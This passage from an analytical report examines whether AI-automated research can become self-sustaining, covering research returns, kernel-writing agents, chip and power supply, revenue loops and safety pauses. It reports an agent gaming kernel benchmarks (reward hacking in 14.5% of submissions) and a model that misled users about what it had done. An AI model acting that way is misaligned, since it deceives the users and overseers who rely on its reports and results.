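In a rough calculation using Tadepalli's figures, counting experiment compute as a research input raises the historical growth of research effort from 2.4-fold to about 3.2-fold a year, which cuts the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. If experiment compute then stays fixed and has two-thirds of the weight in research, extra AI labour has a third of the effect, and the return falls to 0.27. Efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold a year to bring the return back to 1.

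But if the number of useful experiments rises in proportion to efficiency, as Davidson suggests it might, the return rises back to 0.80, which is within the margin of error of 1. The answer therefore depends mostly on whether agents can learn enough from small experiments, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine.

### Temporary spurts

A loop that meets the condition may soon stop meeting it. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons, both of which apply when AI is good at improving only some parts of a system.

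Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, but even making it a thousand times as efficient leaves the whole run less than twice as efficient. Progress looks fast at first, then stalls until agents can improve the other process too.

Some improvements also have a natural ceiling. If chips spend half their time waiting, better code can at most double their output.

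A spurt might also be narrow. Agents could get much better at tasks with a clear score, such as making code faster, without getting better at most of the work that customers pay for. The benchmark results of a developer short of compute would then improve much more than its products.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents to robots that can pick only the low apples on a tree, to explain why an agent that beats a person on a small budget can lose on a large one. If agents can reach 30% of the possible improvements to an algorithm, and one long run finds nine-tenths of these, that run finds 27% of all the improvements. A second identical run finds nine-tenths of the remaining 3%, which adds only 2.7%. The developer then has to rely on people until a better model can find the improvements that current agents can't.

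In this model, each new generation of AI gives progress a one-time boost, and the pace then returns to what people can manage. The boosts grow only if there are enough improvements just beyond the agents' current reach and finding them makes the next generation better by a larger step. Cunningham and Shetty guess that in March 2026 agents could improve a well-optimised algorithm by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work. The model leaves out the new, easy improvements that human discoveries can open up for agents.

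Some of the evidence fits this picture well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, mostly adjustments to existing settings. Together they cut training time by around 11%. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, two improvements made with AI cut the time by 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon, a new training method that people developed for the contest, cut it by 21% and later spread to much larger models.

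METR (2026) used the same contest to measure how much can be spent on agents before people become better value. From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that a 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour. It then gave five AI models access to chips and tracked how much they improved the code per dollar. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, beat people only up to budgets of a few thousand dollars. METR's highest estimate of that limit was $3,000, which corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2%. Total human effort on the contest was worth around $250,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

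Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs, even though training took less than two minutes. METR thinks its setup wasted compute, but doubts that a better one would have raised the agents' best result. The test covered only one small problem, and the agents worked without human help. METR also didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which might find harder improvements.

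### What companies and outsiders have measured

Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how much of the work in each is done by AI. By its count, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings and has published only the totals.

These figures allow a crude check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. If everything Claude doesn't lead needs people, the human share of the work fell from about 99% to 74% in half a year. Using that drop in his formula instead of his own estimate gives a capability return of about 1.8, or 0.8 without the part he attributes to growing training compute. Both are well below 3.45. Leading a task isn't the same as being able to do it, and two readings six months apart don't establish a trend. Still, Tadepalli's finding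 that capability is growing fast enough looks less secure than his central estimate suggests. The same formula implies that, with 74% of the work still needing people, unlimited agents could only about double research output.

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. Such a system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the direction. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. A developer that still has to check and correct its agents can't expand its research just by running more of them.

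The evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to try next with those of its researchers, models released in 2025 did better half the time and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Yet only 4 of 18 Anthropic staff surveyed thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Outside the companies, Trehan and Chopra had AI attempt four research projects autonomously and found weaknesses in both its choice of ideas and how it carried them out.

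METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence that the loop has become important. METR found that progress there had about doubled. According to Globaia's summary, this figure is higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR also warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is speeding up the company's work but can't yet design its own successor unaided.

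### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

Progress can double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. By the formula above, a loop with a strength of 0.5 doubles the speed as long as staff and compute keep growing, and Anthropic's compute was growing fourfold a year. An unusually large increase in training compute could also have raised the pace.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar condition by a different route and also distinguishes fast progress from self-sustaining progress. More money or staff can make progress fast without making it self-sustaining. A real acceleration is hard to recognise in time because a loop that has just crossed the threshold can grow so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that observers may be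 unable to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

Burtsev's model also limits how fast the loop can run, because an improvement helps further research only once a new AI model contains it. If each gain leads to one 1.5 times as large, and a new generation takes six months, gains can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however quickly agents work in between. Amodei's proposed waiting period would lengthen the time between generations, which would slow an acceleration but not necessarily prevent it.

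Companies that learn from each other could cross the threshold together even if none could alone. Suppose two developers each have a loop with a strength of 0.56, and each one's advances also speed up the other's research with a strength of 0.5. Their combined loop then has a strength of 1.06. Improvements spread between companies through published papers, models that rivals can use, and researchers who change jobs, so measurements inside a single company could miss an acceleration across the industry.

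## Whether AI can expand the supply of compute and ease political limits

Even if automated research can't keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips, AI might help developers do more with those chips and get new ones sooner. It could also change how much voters and governments allow developers to build and train. Some of these effects take days, while others depend on factories and power plants that take years to build.

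### More work from existing chips

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves programs. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the agent builds on the most promising ones. The method suits problems where software can measure success, such as making programs run faster.

One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It had been running for over a year when the agent was announced, and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The agent also made an important kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip, 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of that time and that no speedup of it could have saved more.

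Whole chips have a ceiling too. Meta's chips achieved about 40% of their peak rate while training Llama 3.1, so perfect software could have made them at most 2.5 times as productive. Turned around, the delay formula shows how much time a gain of x is worth to a developer whose compute grows g-fold a year:

t = ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

| Improvement | Extra work from the same chips | Time gained at fourfold growth |
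|---|---|---|
| Google's job scheduling | 0.7% | 2 days |
| Gemini's faster kernel | 1% | 3 days |
| OpenAI's two improvements to serving GPT-5.6 | 44%, for customers only | 3 months |
| Chips at their peak rate instead of 50% of it | 100% | 6 months |
| Chips at their peak rate instead of 40% of it | 150% | 8 months |

The last two rows are limits that real programs never reach. Gains like these also come only once, so if a developer's compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, even a 2.5-fold gain would offset the shortfall for only 16 months.

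OpenAI's gains are the largest that a frontier developer has reported. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels used to serve customers and ran hundreds of experiments on generating text faster, though OpenAI describes this as part of "a human-led process". If half of OpenAI's chips serve customers, the 44% gain could free enough of them to increase research compute by 30%, which is worth about ten weeks. But demand was high in 2026, so OpenAI may prefer to use the freed chips to serve more customers.

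Some compute savings aren't limited by hardware. OpenAI changed how the software around Sol retained the model's reasoning and managed its context. This raised Sol's score on a public set of tasks from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, from 13.3% to 38.3%, and cut its output tokens to a sixth of the previous number. Agents could look for more savings of this kind, but results from one set of puzzles are weak evidence of how much they would save on ordinary work.

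### Agents that write kernels

By the autumn of 2026, agents could write kernels that ran faster than many that experts maintain. *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave a general coding agent an objective, a few constraints and access to Nvidia B200 chips, with no special tools or advice on optimisation. On eight of ten operations, the agent's kernels ran 1.14 to 2.34 times as fast as the best open-source versions. On one part of FlashAttention-4, which experts had tuned especially hard, its kernel ran at only 77% of the speed of theirs. The agent also had an easier task than the experts, because it wrote a separate kernel for each input size, whereas a library has to handle many sizes.

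People can still help agents with the hardest kernels. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) first built an autonomous agent with many tools. Its kernel stalled at half the speed of FlashAttention-3, the version of FlashAttention for Nvidia's older chips. They then let people question a simpler agent, for example about whether a limit it had reported came from the hardware or from its own design. On the same task and hardware, that agent's kernel reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed.

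A longer effort produced a kernel 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on average, though only 1.10 times as fast on input sizes taken from real use. The work still depended on people but took little of their attention. Across the whole project, they sent 162 messages, typically a sentence or two long, while the agent used its tools 11,500 times.

Kernels that people have already tuned heavily have less room for improvement. *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark for ordinary processors, compares kernels' performance with the hardware's theoretical limit. It reports that expert-written kernels in two libraries reached only 7% to 8% of that limit, while the best agents' kernels reached two to three times as much. In a third library, the expert-written kernels reached 43%, and no agent matched them. Frontier developers have strong reasons to tune the kernels that use most of their compute, so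 the easiest large gains are probably elsewhere.

Some apparent gains in kernel speed are false. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) scored kernels on a scale where 0.5 matches a reference version and 1 matches the hardware's limit. Their agent's median score was 0.732, but the checks flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking, or gaming the test instead of writing a faster kernel. Someone has to keep improving the tests as agents find new ways around them.

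Searching for faster kernels also uses chips. *KREX* (2026) describes a production system where users submit more than 300,000 kernel tests a day. An agent that reserves a chip for its whole session keeps the chip busy only 3.4% of the time, because the agent spends most of the session thinking. Sharing chips between agents could remove much of this waste.

AI may expand supply most by letting developers use more kinds of chips. Software written for one company's chips often runs poorly on another's until engineers rewrite the kernels. Meta built an agent to rewrite them for several kinds of AI chip, and *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that it cut the work from weeks to hours, with speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on some production tasks. A developer that can adapt its software this quickly can rent whichever chips are available, which helps with a shortage at one supplier but not with a shortage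 of the memory or wafers that all suppliers need.

### Designing and making new chips

AI already contributes to chip design. Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google included the change in a later TPU after checking that the circuit still worked. *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers now regularly use the agent to design the next generation of TPUs. The agent also took two days to find better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The company gives no figure for how much faster or cheaper these changes made the finished chips.

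An older result shows how hard such claims are to check. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that a learning system could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. When Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they found that older methods and commercial software often did better.

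Google replied that the critics had skipped pretraining on earlier chips and used too little compute. Google's continued use of the system for its TPUs is good evidence that its engineers find it useful, but weaker evidence that the system beats the best alternatives, because outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's own designs.

Faster chip design could still matter a great deal. Suppose each new generation of chips takes two years and is about 2.1 times as fast as the last, which matches the 44% annual improvement that Epoch AI assumed in 2024. If AI shortened the cycle to 18 months with the same gain per generation, chips would improve by 63% a year. With the number of chips growing 74% a year, new compute would grow 2.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. This estimate is optimistic because part of each generation's gain comes from better manufacturing processes, which AI would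 also have to speed up.

Chips designed with AI still need factories, and new plants and lithography machines take years to build. AI has sped up some manufacturing software. For example, Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster. But faster simulations don't increase the supply of ASML's machines or trained construction workers. The first large benefit would probably come from new chip designs that get more computation out of each wafer, a year or more after engineers finish them.

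### Electricity

The clearest AI result for power grids concerns AC optimal power flow, a calculation that finds the cheapest way to run a grid's power plants without overloading lines or breaking voltage limits. Google had trained a neural network to solve it, but only 14% of the network's answers were feasible. Google DeepMind reports that this share rose to more than 88% after researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve the network.

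Better answers should take less computation to correct, but about one in eight still breaks a limit. Google didn't mention any grid operator using the method in its announcement. Better grid operation could eventually reduce congestion on existing lines, but it wouldn't supply a region that has too few power plants.

Connection studies use similar simulations, so AI might speed those up too. In April 2025, PJM announced a project with Google and Tapestry, which is part of Google's parent company, to build AI tools for processing connection requests. A new power plant typically gets a connection agreement 34 months after applying and a working connection after 55 months, so even if AI made the first stage instantaneous, the plant would still wait 21 months. AI would save less than the full 34 months, because faster studies wouldn't shorten negotiations or stop developers from filing speculative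 requests.

Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced in July 2025 that they would use AI to draft the engineering and safety reports required for nuclear permit applications. Regulators would still have to review the reports, and reactors take years to build, so even a large reduction in paperwork is unlikely to add much electricity before the 2030s.

Software could help sooner by running the kind of flexible data centres that Norris and colleagues studied. Deciding which jobs to pause when the grid is at capacity is a scheduling problem, much like the one AlphaEvolve worked on for Google's data centres. A developer could change its schedule within weeks, but the utility would still need to accept flexible use in exchange for an earlier connection.

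### The loop through revenue

Better models also expand the supply of compute by earning money that developers spend on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which progress in one field of research helps the others. For example, better software might speed up chip design, and better chips might speed up software research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

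The general condition uses a matrix. Each entry gives the percentage by which a 1% increase in one input, such as algorithmic efficiency or training compute, raises the rate at which another accumulates. Progress accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI and obtain a sum of separate loops. If the supply of data is fixed and the return to research is 1, their condition becomes:

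s + 6.5y + 6.5wy > 1

Here s is the strength of the software loop, y is the fractional increase in the developer's budget from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and w is the weight of compute in research. The second term represents larger training runs, and the third represents more compute for experiments and agents.

If w is two-thirds, each point has to raise the budget by about 4% when s is 0.56, and by about 7% when s is 0.28. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has been tripling each year. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 took about 14 months, so at that rate revenue grew by roughly 8% per point.

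On these rough numbers, the economic loop could push a developer past the threshold even though the software loop can't alone. This holds only if better models caused nearly all of the revenue growth, or at least half of it under the more generous value of s. It also assumes that each extra dollar buys as much compute as the last. One developer can outbid others for chips, but when the whole industry has more to spend and factories are already full, the extra spending raises prices rather than the number of chips.

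The loop looks far weaker for the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. At the recent pace, the index would rise about 41 points in that time, so output would grow by about 0.02% per point. The executives may be underestimating AI, but its effect on output would have to be about 200 times what they expect to reach the lower threshold.

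Using revenue to buy more compute also takes longer than using a better algorithm, which can help with the next experiment on the same day. A better model first has to win customers, and the developer then has to order compute 12 to 18 months ahead from suppliers who may need years to expand. If each gain leads to another 1.5 times as large, gains grow 2.25-fold a year when the loop takes six months, but only 1.22-fold when it takes two years. Investors can shorten the wait by providing money in advance of expected revenue, but they can also withdraw when their expectations fall, as they began to do in the autumn of 2026.

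In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if further tasks are automated quickly enough. The 5% figure suggests that AI needn't run the factories before the loops reinforce each other. The assumption about software is much more demanding, since Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026. Six years is also a long time to wait for a developer that runs short of power or chips in 2028.

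### Shortening pauses with automated safety research

Automated safety research could help with delays that developers adopt because they don't yet trust their models. Suppose a developer has to finish a fixed amount of safety work before it resumes training. AI does a share p of the work k times as fast as people, and people do the rest before or after. The pause shrinks to this fraction of its original length:

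1 − p + p/k

A six-week pause shrinks to a little over three weeks if AI does half the work ten times as fast, and to just over one week if it does nine-tenths of the work at that speed.

Some safety work already suits automated search. Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) concludes that automated search is promising for safety problems that researchers can reduce to improving one or a few numbers. It also recommends tracking measures that the search doesn't target, because results on these can lag behind.

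This problem is more serious for safety than for speed. An engineer can easily time a suspicious kernel again. A safety method that scores well for the wrong reason may seem to justify ending a pause, and its failure may not become clear until the developer has trained or released the next model. Many reasons for a pause also can't be expressed as a number. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misled users about what it had done, and people have to judge how much of that behaviour is acceptable.

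A pause may also stop the best automated researchers from working. In September 2026, OpenAI suspended both training and internal use of its most capable models, so those models couldn't help end the pause. Amodei's proposed waiting period avoids this by exempting safety research. But the exemption makes sense only if the developer can trust the new model's work, which may be what the pause is meant to establish. An older, better-understood model could do some of the work with less risk, but more slowly.

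### More capable AI and more opposition

So far, capable agents have caused more delay than automated safety research is known to have removed. OpenAI's two pauses, both after incidents with its own models, delayed it by up to 25 days. Each of AlphaEvolve's reported savings for Google equaled two or three days of compute growth. The two companies' experiences aren't directly comparable, but they show that one serious incident can easily outweigh a useful efficiency gain.

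Faster progress could also strengthen the political case for limits. Cunningham and colleagues warn that workers may find it harder to adjust when technology changes quickly, as some economists think they did when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing jobs. They also note that the Trump administration, which had taken a hands-off approach, responded to Anthropic's Mythos with new policies. They think even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue and therefore growth in compute.

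Researchers who take rapid self-improvement seriously also want controls. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that policymakers should urgently get better information about automated research and develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. If governments follow this advice, clear evidence that the software loop is working could lead to new restrictions on developers.

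AI might instead win support by being useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of how much money people would accept to give up AI chatbots. It estimated that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn. Yet voters overwhelmingly backed local limits on data centres in November 2026. Both results make sense if people can use a chatbot wherever its data centre is, while people who live nearby bear the noise and higher electricity bills.

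More efficient software would help with local complaints if it led developers to build fewer data centres. But as long as demand exceeds supply, greater efficiency mostly lets developers serve more customers from the same sites. AI is more likely to ease opposition slowly, as voters see benefits and attribute them to AI, than to give developers a tool against a county moratorium.

The delays in the table are rough judgements of how soon AI could noticeably ease each limit once a suitable tool exists.

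| Limit | What AI could contribute | Shortest plausible delay | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done by existing chips | Faster kernels and better scheduling, up to about 2.5-fold in total | Days to months | Good for small gains, though developers report their own results |
| Chip design | More work per wafer | 1 to 2 years | Moderate: Google uses AI designs, but their effect on finished chips is unclear |
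| Chip and memory factories | Faster simulations, perhaps faster construction | 2 years or more | Weak |
| Use of the existing grid | Flexible data centres and better power-flow calculations | Weeks to months | Weak: good test results, little evidence from real grids |
| New power plants and connections | Faster studies and permit applications | 2 years or more | Weak: mostly announced projects |
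| Money | More revenue to spend on compute | Months for rented chips, 12 to 18 months for new capacity | Good that revenue rises, weak that the loop sustains itself |
| Pauses for safety | Faster testing and repairs | Weeks | Weak: a few measurable tasks |
| Public opposition | Visible benefits that might win support | Years | Very weak, with recent votes pointing the other way |
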